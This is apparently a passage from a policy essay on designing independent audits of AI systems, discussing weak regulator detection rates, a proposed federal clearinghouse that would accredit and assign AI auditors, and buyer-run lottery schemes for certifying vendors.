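In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. If all 17 were real, the city's detection rate was about 6%. In the certifier example, a detection rate that low would require a re-inspection rate of 170%, which is impossible. The city was checking employers, not certifiers, but a regulator can fail in the same way with either, and a random sample is of little use if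 the person examining it doesn't know what to look for.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, published the day before the White House accord. Under the proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms and accredit those that met minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. The clearinghouse would assign their auditors, so those companies could not shop for a lenient one and auditors would not have to please them to get more work.

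Assigning auditors would not be enough on its own, for the reasons Duflo and colleagues give. An assigned auditor can still skip work to save money, or take a side payment, unless someone repeats part of the audit. The clearinghouse would be well placed to arrange this, because it would know about every audit and could choose a different accredited firm to repeat a sample.

The weakness of a voluntary clearinghouse is that a developer expecting a bad result can stay out, so the companies that join may be those that least need checking. Even Gujarat's compulsory system had this problem. About 30% of the sampled factories filed no audit in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty factories were among them. A voluntary clearinghouse would need to offer something developers want, such as access to government contracts or cheaper insurance. Legal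 protection would also attract them, but patients would lose legal claims as a result.

A federal body could also come under political pressure. The memo itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A president who could replace the head of the clearinghouse might press it to assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make this harder, since anyone could check the draw. The rules for getting onto the list would still need oversight, because whoever controls the list could fill it with friendly auditors.

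Buyers don't have to wait for Congress. A group of hospitals could tell vendors that it will accept certificates only from a laboratory it has drawn at random from a list of, say, six. Each vendor would pay a standard fee into an account controlled by the group, which would spend part of the money on having a different laboratory repeat one in eight assessments. An insurer could run the same scheme and make it a condition of the hospitals' policies. Vendors would still bear the cost, but they could no longer choose the certifier or withhold its fee.
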